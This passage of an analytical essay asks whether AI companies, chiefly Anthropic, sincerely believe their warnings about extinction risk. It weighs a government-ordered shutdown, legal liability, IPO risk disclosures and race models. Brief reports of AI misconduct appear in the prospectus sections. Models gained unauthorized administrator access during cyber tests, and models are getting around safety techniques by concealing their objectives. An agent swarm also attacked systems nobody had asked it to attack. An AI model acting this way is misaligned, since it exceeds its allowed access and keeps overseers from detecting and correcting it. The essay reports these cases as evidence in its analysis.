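Anthropic trained a new safeguard to block the behavior Amazon had reported, and it agreed to work with the government on standards for testing models. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after a shutdown of almost three weeks.

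### The Pentagon dispute

The government had already punished Anthropic once that year, for a different reason. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. They could not agree, and in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defense contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

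This dispute was about limits on how a customer could use the product, so the lost business shouldn't count as a cost of warning about extinction. The loss is some evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a stated principle, but a company could hold that principle firmly and still think the risk of extinction was zero.

### How far the warnings contributed

Several commentators thought Anthropic had brought the June directive on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that a company that describes its product as "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). Lawfare ran a column telling Anthropic to stop talking about how dangerous its models are. SE Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, thought Amodei had directly asked for the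 shutdown in his essay.

SE Gyges's argument is the weakest of these. Amodei asked for a law with outside testing and protection against arbitrary decisions, and two days is a short time for an essay to change a government's policy. Agencies were also worried before the essay came out. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organizations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China.

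The months of warnings about Mythos are a more plausible cause. People find jailbreaks in AI models all the time, but the Treasury Secretary does not usually alert officials to them. This one was alarming because the safeguards restricted access to capabilities that Anthropic had spent two months describing. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none exceeded Mythos's capability level.

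But that official was talking about what the model could do. If Mythos was dangerous, its abilities would have caused both Anthropic's warnings and the government's alarm, and officials might have been alarmed without the warnings. They had their own evidence, since American agencies had helped decide who should get Mythos. Some also distrusted what Anthropic said. Sacks had called its warnings fear-mongering, so they probably didn't persuade him to back a shutdown.

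DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. This again suggests that officials were reacting to capability in general, although Anthropic's warnings may have led them to worry about every company's models.

Most likely, the warnings made a small discovery look like a large one, and bad relations made the response harsher. Anthropic's rivals could conclude that frightening a government is dangerous even for a company that wants regulation, because it may get a sudden order instead of the law it asked for.

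The shutdown was expensive. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, described how it made investors consider whether the government might switch off the company's main product overnight. A company that did not believe its own warnings would have faced much the same expense, so the expense doesn't show whether Anthropic was sincere in April.

Anthropic's later actions are better evidence. After June it knew that alarming officials could cost it weeks of sales, so a company warning only for advantage would have had good reason to say less. Instead, Anthropic endorsed the Massachusetts evaluations in July, and its leaders did not tone down their warnings in September. This is moderate evidence of sincerity, and it would be stronger if the shutdown had lasted longer or if Anthropic had not by then repaired much of its relationship with Washington.

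### When asking for regulation separates the companies

Endorsing a bill usually costs a company less than it seems to. In the earlier example, a rule would cost a company 12 in lost profit, and being believed sincere is worth 10. If the company's endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points, the expected cost is only 0.6. The cost would exceed 10 only if the endorsement raised that chance by more than 83 points. One endorsement earns much less trust than the full 10, so the actual gap between cost and benefit is smaller. But a company that has little influence over a bill, or expects a veto, can endorse it at almost no expected cost.

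A request for regulation is therefore most informative when the company's support could decide the outcome and the rule would hurt the company at least as much as its competitors. Opposition from rivals of similar size helps rule out ordinary capture, as it did in Massachusetts. To rule out the narrower kind of capture, we would need to know each company's compliance costs, which none of them has published.

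The content of the rule matters too. Only a sincere company would see any benefit in the power to block models, which Amodei has proposed. Published outside evaluations can also separate sincere companies from insincere ones, because they can expose a company that exaggerates or hides the danger of its models. A company that has described its models honestly has much less to fear from publication. Evaluators can examine only existing models, however, so they could not test Hubinger's estimate for the next decade.

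By these standards, Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations is the best evidence of sincerity in either company's lobbying record, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on what Anthropic does next. The state House passed its version of the bill without the AI provisions, and the two chambers have until January 5, 2027 to agree on a text (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If Anthropic is sincere, it should be pressing the negotiators hard to keep the evaluations, in private as well as on X. If it lets the evaluations be dropped without a fight, it will have given up very little by endorsing them.

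## What a warning does to a company's legal liability

Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). This is true, although the same statements could sometimes help Anthropic in court.

### Evidence of what the company knew

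People harmed by an AI system would often sue for negligence. They would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Whether care was reasonable depends partly on what the company could have foreseen. Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his formula, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of harm without the precaution and *L* is the size of the loss.

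Suppose a safeguard would have cost $50 million and prevented a $2 billion cyberattack. With a 1% chance of the attack, the expected loss was $20 million, and skipping the safeguard was reasonable. With a 10% chance, the expected loss was $200 million, and skipping it was negligent. Each side would normally hire experts to argue about that probability, but a plaintiff who can quote the company's own scientists giving a high number can prove it much more easily.

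In federal court, a plaintiff can generally use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's work and was made while the employee still worked there. Evan Hubinger's post about extinction seems to meet both conditions, while Jacob Coxon's thread announcing that he had quit may fail the second. California's state courts are stricter and ask whether the company authorized the employee to speak for it.

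The plaintiff must also show that the company could have foreseen harm of the same general kind. Hubinger's estimate was for AI killing everyone, which is very different from a cyberattack on a hospital. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) also notes that most headlines left out Hubinger's caveat, in his post, that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. Anthropic's lawyers might cite that caveat in a case about a current model.

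Specific warnings are more useful to plaintiffs than vague ones. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic says in its prospectus that its most capable models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. If somebody used Claude to build such a weapon, the victims' families could cite that sentence as strong evidence that Anthropic knew of the risk. A company that wants only publicity therefore has a legal reason to keep its warnings vague.

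Admitting ignorance could also help a plaintiff argue that a company is liable even if it was careful. Courts can impose this liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the usual test, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if few people engage in it. A plaintiff arguing that training frontier models qualifies could quote Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

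A company's knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which the defendant pays as punishment, on top of compensating the victim. California allows them in such cases if the plaintiff proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant acted with malice, which includes a willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, a senior person must have taken part in the conduct or approved it.

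The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old boy. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, but its managers sold the car without making inexpensive fixes. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

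An executive who puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, then trains a more capable model, has given plaintiffs evidence that the company knew of the danger. Plaintiffs must also prove that the company disregarded it, which is harder because a company that tested its models, hired safety researchers and asked for regulation can argue that it took the danger seriously.

Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI quoted what Sam Altman wrote in 2015 about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence. Musk alleged that Altman had exploited Musk's fear of AI to get his money and help, so he used the warning to support that claim rather than to prove that AI is dangerous. A plaintiff can therefore use a warning against a company by arguing either that the speaker believed it or that he didn't.

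### Which company pays more for a warning

The legal cost of a warning is evidence of sincerity only if it would be higher for an insincere company. It may well be lower, because a company that sees no danger does not expect to be sued over a disaster.

Suppose proving that a company knew of the danger would add $2 billion to the damages after a disaster. The sincere company puts the chance of that disaster at 10%, and the insincere one at 0.1%. Lawyers can demand a company's internal emails, so they would probably find out what the sincere company knew even if it said nothing publicly. The insincere company's emails contain no worries about a disaster, so its public warning would be the main evidence against it.

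| | Sincere company | Insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate of the chance of disaster | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that lawyers prove knowledge if it stays silent | 80% | 0% |
| Chance that lawyers prove knowledge if it warns | 100% | 75% |
| Expected legal cost of warning | $40 million | $1.5 million |

If a disaster happens, the warning does more damage to the insincere company than to the sincere one. But the insincere company considers a disaster so unlikely that it would still expect the warning to cost it much less. For smaller accidents that both companies expect, both would have incriminating emails, so the warning would cost them about the same.

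The numbers are invented, but any penalty that applies only if the feared event happens has the same problem, because the people who fear the event most expect to pay the most.

### What a warning to users can excuse

A warning can also protect a company from liability. Under American product liability law, a product can be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger, even if nothing else is wrong with it. A good warning lets users avoid the danger or decide not to buy the product. Courts are still deciding when an AI system counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

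An executive's remarks about extinction would rarely satisfy the duty to warn, because a warning has to reach the user and describe the danger that caused the injury. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in 2025 after their teenage son's suicide, claimed that the company had failed to warn people about risks of using ChatGPT. OpenAI could hardly rebut that claim by citing Altman's old blog post about superhuman machine intelligence. A warning also does not usually excuse a dangerous design if the maker could reasonably have built a safer one.

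A warning to users also does very little for people who never chose the product. If the roofer tells a homeowner that her roof may collapse, she can stay out of the house, but he has not protected the neighbor whose car is parked under it. A company that buys Claude may know and accept some of its risks, but the victims of a pathogen that somebody designed with Claude's help did not accept any. A public warning might reach these people, but they could do little with it. Extinction is the extreme case, since nearly everyone at risk is a bystander.

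More lawsuits may settle some of these questions. *Anthropic's IPO and AI's reckoning with scale* (2026), a commentary, predicted that similar lawsuits would follow if Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI survived early motions to dismiss. It also argued that negligence and failure-to-warn cases are a slow and unpredictable way to govern AI and encourage companies to restrict their products too much.

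### Why companies disclose risks to investors

Securities law gives companies a much stronger reason to warn. Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement includes a prospectus, which must describe risk factors, the things that could harm the company or the investment.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration statement misstated a material fact or omitted one that investors needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they took reasonable care. Investors can recover no more than the offering price of their shares.

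A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. An unlikely disaster can therefore be material if it would destroy the company.

Investors cannot easily complain that a company hid a danger it described in its prospectus. Ervine (2026) explains in *Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, a post on a securities law blog, that these warnings, called risk factors, exist partly to protect the company from lawsuits. But the company must not describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for allegedly describing a security flaw this way.

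Anthropic's lawyers seem to have been careful to disclose past failures as well as future risks. The prospectus says that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". According to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), it also discloses that four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to get administrator access, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information.

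### What Anthropic told its investors

In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. Mills puts that section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's offering. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, xAI, is a more recent comparison. About 38 of the 277 main pages in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May, cover risk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

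However, the length of a risk section is poor evidence of alarm. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose many risks. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words for its risk section. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems, such as computing contracts and large customers.

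Anthropic's prospectus says that people "both within our organization" and elsewhere have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and operate it with appropriate safeguards. The sentence gives no probability and doesn't say that Anthropic itself shares the concerns.

Other passages are more direct. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It adds that its models do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic's staff know whether these claims about its own systems are true.

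State of AI predicted in September that the filing would describe catastrophe in business terms such as regulation, reputation and liability, and it was largely right. Ortutay quotes the filing's warning that a serious accident involving any company's frontier AI might lead to a public backlash and new rules that "could adversely affect our business".

### Would an insincere company have written the same thing?

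The prospectus can reasonably be read as evidence of sincerity. Anthropic made its statements under a law that can be very expensive to break, and it went further than other companies had. When Ervine searched existing filings in February, she found milder language about "ethical issues" that might harm a company's reputation. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. Musk has also said that AI could threaten humanity, yet SpaceX evidently thought it could say less about it. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI is a smaller part of what its investors were buying.

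Leaving the danger out of its prospectus would probably have exposed Anthropic to more liability than including it. Hubinger had just told the public that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. If the prospectus had ignored this and the company's shares had later collapsed after an accident, investors' lawyers would have made his post one of their first exhibits. An insincere company with the same public record would also have included the warning, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

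Anthropic gave the SEC confidential drafts before it filed publicly, and the SEC normally publishes such drafts later. The drafts could show whether the words "within our organization" were there before Hubinger's post. If they were, the post cannot have forced Anthropic to include them, though the company's earlier warnings might have.

Section 11 also mostly penalizes companies for hiding a danger they believe in, rather than for exaggerating one. An investor who buys shares after reading an exaggerated warning has usually not lost money because of the exaggeration, so she has nothing to sue for. Section 11 therefore does more to make a company's reassurances credible than its warnings, because it does little to stop the company from warning of a danger it doesn't believe in.

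The prospectus would have been stronger evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe if it had stated the warning as the company's own opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that an opinion in a registration statement counts as an untrue statement of fact if the speaker does not sincerely hold it. The law therefore distinguishes sincerity from accuracy, as we need to here. If the prospectus had said "we believe there is a substantial chance that AI will cause human extinction", that statement would have been false if Anthropic's leaders privately thought otherwise. The statement that others have raised concerns would be true even if Dario Amodei considered those concerns nonsense.

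*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays the danger "quite a lot". If that's right, Anthropic gave investors a milder account than its staff gave the public. This counts somewhat against the idea that the company uses warnings of extinction to attract investors, because a prospectus is where it would most want to do so. But securities lawyers make everything sound milder, so I don't put much weight on this.

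OpenAI's prospectus would be a better comparison than SpaceX's, since OpenAI's business and public record are closer to Anthropic's. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's offering. If they chose nearly the same sentence as Anthropic's lawyers, the wording would look like standard legal caution. If they left out extinction despite Altman's past statements, Anthropic's disclosure would seem more voluntary.

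### Losses too large to insure

The prospectus also says insurance might not cover a catastrophe. Nolan quotes its warning that individual insurers, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may not have enough capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise.

This is stronger evidence about the size of a disaster than about its probability. Insurers could not pay for a trillion-dollar accident whether its chance was 10% or one in a million, so a company that privately thought the chance was tiny could truthfully make the same statement.

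The price of insurance for a smaller disaster would be more informative. Suppose an insurer inspected Anthropic's safeguards and agreed to cover $1 billion of damage from an AI accident for $30 million a year. To expect to at least break even, it would have to think the chance of paying the full amount was at most about 3% a year. That would be the insurer's belief, not Anthropic's, but the insurer would lose money if it was wrong.

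Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a more ordinary loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Warnings could make coverage harder to get, since liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. After an accident, an insurer might cite Hubinger's post to deny a claim, just as a plaintiff might cite it in a lawsuit.

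### Fines for false statements

California's SB 53, the 2025 disclosure law that Anthropic backed, comes closer to penalizing an insincere warning. It forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. It also bans companies above its revenue threshold from making misleading statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

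The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Many accounts of how AI could cause extinction would fit this definition.

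The ban covers exaggeration as well as denial, so it could apply to a company that invented a danger to impress customers. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company would not qualify for this exemption if it sincerely believed something absurd or if it made a plausible claim it did not believe. Even then, the state would have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading, so an insincere warning that turned out to be accurate might not break the law.

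A company that doesn't believe its own warnings could face a dilemma that a sincere company would not. After an accident, its executives might want to testify that the warnings were only marketing, to help them argue that they had not knowingly endangered anyone. But they would then be admitting that they had misled the public about catastrophic risk.

In practice, this legal risk is small. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. By Mowshowitz's figure, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The attorney general would also have trouble showing that a 10% estimate was false, though emails in which executives laughed about the estimate would help if they were found. A court also might not treat a personal post like Hubinger's as a statement by Anthropic.

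New York's RAISE Act has similar penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. If the maker of a general-purpose model gives misleading information in response to a formal request from the European Commission, it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion. This fine doesn't cover interviews or posts on X, so a regulator could learn more about what a company believes by asking formally than by reading the news.

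### Disasters that nobody can sue over

All these penalties weaken as the disaster gets larger. A company cannot pay out more than it has, and its shareholders can normally lose only what they invested. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion faces a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the expected cost to the company is at most $20 billion, because it would run out of money after paying a fifth of the claims.

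Extinction is the extreme case of this problem. Ervine asks, "Who could sue in an AI extinction scenario?", and the answer is nobody. No court would remain to order punitive damages, and the company would lose everything whether or not it had warned people. Hubinger's warning can add to the company's legal costs only after a smaller disaster that leaves plaintiffs, judges and a solvent defendant.

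In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution to the problem that a company could never pay for a catastrophe after it happened. If a smaller accident showed that the company had risked a much larger, uninsurable one, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay something for that risk before a catastrophe happened.

Someone would have to estimate the larger risk, and the company's own warnings would be obvious evidence. A company that had announced a 10% chance of extinction would have trouble arguing in court that the chance was one in a million, while a rival that had said nothing would be freer to argue for a low number. Companies might respond by saying less. To avoid a similar problem, American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, since defendants might otherwise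 be afraid to make them. Courts could protect published risk estimates in the same way, but this would also reduce the legal risk of publishing insincere ones.

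## Whether continued scaling shows that the companies do not believe their warnings

A court can usually make a company pay for its warnings only after an accident, but anyone can already watch what the company does. If a roofer said that a roof had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing and then moved his family in under it, most people would decide that he didn't mean it. Many people reason the same way about AI companies:

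1. Anyone who believed that AI had a 10% or higher chance of causing human extinction would stop building more capable AI.
2. The companies have not stopped.
3. Therefore, the companies do not believe that the chance is 10% or higher.

The argument is attractive because it relies on expensive actions instead of cheap talk. Critics made a milder version of it in response to the July 2026 letter in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace the technology. The AI Daily Brief summarized one complaint, which was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could, in theory, stop itself.

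### The companies did not stop

Some of the people who signed that letter could have slowed their own companies down. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao were among more than 1,200 signatories. In 2026, new models followed the warnings within months.

| Warning | Next major release by the same company |
|---|---|
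| January: Amodei's long essay on the dangers of powerful AI | June 9: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| July 28: the letter on pacing, signed by Amodei and Pachocki | Early September: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| September 12: Amodei's call for the industry to slow down | November 9: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |

In September, two months before Anthropic released its next model, Amodei (2026) gave an unusually concrete warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

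The release did not break his word, because the same essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It did not contradict Evan Hubinger's warning either, since Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low and feared later ones. A company can sell a model it considers safe and warn about its successors without contradicting itself, but the sales help pay for those successors.

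### How fast Anthropic was moving

The best evidence of Anthropic's pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that an Anthropic index combining scores on many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The estimate applies only to well-specified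 tasks, which are easier to score than messy ones.

METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

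In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which use scarce computing power, so researchers must get through perhaps four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers tenfold. If that is even half right, Anthropic could slow down considerably without laying anyone off, by using its models less in its own research.

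Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrast METR's finding with Amodei's request that everyone slow down. METR measured a year that ended in October, and Amodei made his request on September 12, so almost all of the acceleration came before it. He also gave the acceleration as his first reason for the request. METR's figure therefore shows Anthropic's pace when its chief executive called for a slowdown, and only a later measurement could show whether the company then slowed down.

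### When a believer would keep going

The companies have not stopped scaling, so the argument depends on whether a company that believed its warnings would have stopped. That depends less on the size of the risk than on how much the risk would fall if one company stopped.

Suppose a chief executive thinks that the chance of extinction is 20% if her company continues. If it stops, she thinks the chance is 19%, because her rivals would build much the same systems. Let the value she places on surviving be 1, and let *g* be whatever extra she gets from continuing, such as money, influence or the satisfaction of the work. She enjoys *g* only if she survives. Continuing is worth 0.80 × (1 + *g*) to her and stopping is worth 0.81, so she continues if

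*g* > 0.81/0.80 − 1 = 1.25%.

If stopping would instead cut the risk to 10%, stopping is worth 0.90, and *g* would have to exceed 12.5%.

For someone who expects to live another 40 years, 1.25% of the value of survival is about six months of life. Many people would give that up for a fortune and a place in history. The higher threshold equals five years, which would make more of them hesitate.

A more frightened executive might be no more willing to stop. If she thought the risk was 50% with her company and 49.5% without it, she would continue for any gain above 1%. She could sincerely believe in the danger and still behave the same way as someone who saw none.

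This calculation assumes she cares mainly about herself. If she cares equally about everyone, one percentage point of extinction risk means about 80 million expected deaths, and no salary could justify that. She would continue only if she expected enormous benefits for other people, or if she thought stopping would not reduce the risk.

Amodei gives two reasons to keep building AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that not building it either deprives people of such benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". These reasons partly undercut each other, because if others would build AI anyway, most of the cures would arrive without Anthropic. The stronger case for continuing is that Anthropic makes the whole industry more careful. If Amodei thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% with Anthropic and 21% without it, he should continue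 even if he gains nothing personally.

A company may keep scaling because it thinks the risk is small, or because it thinks the risk is large but that quitting would hardly change it, so continued scaling doesn't show which it believes.

### What models of the race assume

Economists have studied whether companies that understand a shared danger would still race toward it. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what a company loses by coming second and whether it can respond to its rivals.

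In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers two competitors racing to deploy a system that could cause a disaster for both of them, where the winner takes everything. Tan argues that the harm from the disaster cancels out of their decision, because each would suffer it whoever deployed the system. On this argument, a company could believe its warnings and still keep scaling.

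In a simplified example, winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and the system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster whichever competitor deploys it.

| Cost of a disaster to each competitor | Expected result of deploying first | Expected result of letting the rival deploy first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −100 | −200 |
| 10,000 | −1,900 | −2,000 |

Deploying first is better by 100 in both rows, even though both competitors would prefer that nobody deployed the system. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which competitors go ahead despite an expected loss. A competitor in this region could believe its own alarming warnings and still race.

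The cancellation is exact only if holding back does not reduce the danger. If it lowered the chance of disaster from 20% to 19%, the two options would be equally good when the harm from a disaster was 10,000, and holding back would be better when the harm was greater. The winner-takes-all assumption is also doubtful for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars, and neither has made the other's business worthless.

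Gan (2026) models a similar race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three companies are moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A company that reaches the more advanced AI earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

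In the model, the three companies take 18 months to make this journey when they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, at the level best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. The companies race even though they know both outcomes.

However, Gan assumed that companies would race this fast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition to match that speed. We can use the model to work out how badly companies would have to want to win. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Companies that did not care about beating one another would accept a month's delay for less than a tenth of that reduction. So a company that privately believed in a 75%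 risk and still raced would need a very strong desire to win, or a strong fear of what would happen if somebody else did.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the skeptics more support. It models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. When the hazard is low, the only equilibrium is a race. At intermediate levels, the companies may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

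Suppose the two companies' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant chance of disaster each year, both would earn more by pacing together when that chance is above 5%, the growth they give up by pacing. If it is only slightly above 5%, they might still race because neither trusts the other.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, so when they hold back, they do so out of self-interest. If real companies face similar choices, their continued racing is some evidence that they do not think the danger is high, at least relative to what they stand to earn. But it doesn't show that they think the danger is negligible, since intermediate risk can also produce a race.

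The two models give such different results partly because the companies in them have different amounts of freedom. In Gan's model, each company settles on one constant research share, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies can pause, watch their rival and resume. Real companies can also pause and resume, but they see their rivals' released AI systems more clearly than unreleased ones. Fudenberg and Koh find that such secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

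### People in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave when they know the risk. It analyzed the choices of 338 participants who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the greater their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

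The researchers expected people facing a 90% maximum risk to play more safely than people facing 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move, with players more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. Falling behind also seemed to encourage Unsafe choices. The researchers looked for these two patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so both need confirming.

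Every player knew the maximum risk, yet an observer could not have told the 60% group from the 90% group by their moves alone. This makes it harder to infer a company's private risk estimate from its speed. But players were not risking their lives, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If a setback could have harmed everyone else too, players might have been more careful, or less careful because they would no longer have borne all the harm themselves.

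### The leader's excuse

In all these models, a worried company can defend continuing by saying that if it stops, someone else will build the technology. This is sometimes true, but it is also convenient, because each of three companies can point to the other two, and an insincere company would say the same thing.

Amodei seems aware of the problem. Quartz summarized his January essay as arguing that the prize is so large that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, which would include Anthropic. Quartz also described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

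The defense is weakest for the leading company. A laggard that quits may change very little, but the leader sets the pace that others are trying to match. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote* noted that Anthropic's previous model already led on most benchmarks and that Fable 5 widened the gap slightly. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader pauses at some point until either safety research or its rival catches up, which means giving up its lead without dropping out of the race.

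A leading company that quit might also reduce the risk by more than its share of the work would suggest. If Anthropic announced that it was closing because its technology could kill everyone and it did not know how to make the technology safe, governments that had ignored its essays might take this more seriously. In the earlier example, stopping cut the risk from 20% to 19%. If there were also a one-in-five chance that the announcement led governments to impose rules that cut the risk to 10%, the expected risk after stopping would be 17.2%, and the gain needed to justify continuing would rise from 1.25% to 3.5%.

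One chance in five may be too optimistic. Observers would probably dismiss a struggling company's closure as a business failure presented as a matter of principle, though this would be harder with a company that had just raised $81 billion. Rivals might hire its staff and take over its customers, and governments might do nothing. In Gan's model, when one company slows to the pace that would be best for the group, the others slow down too, but only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

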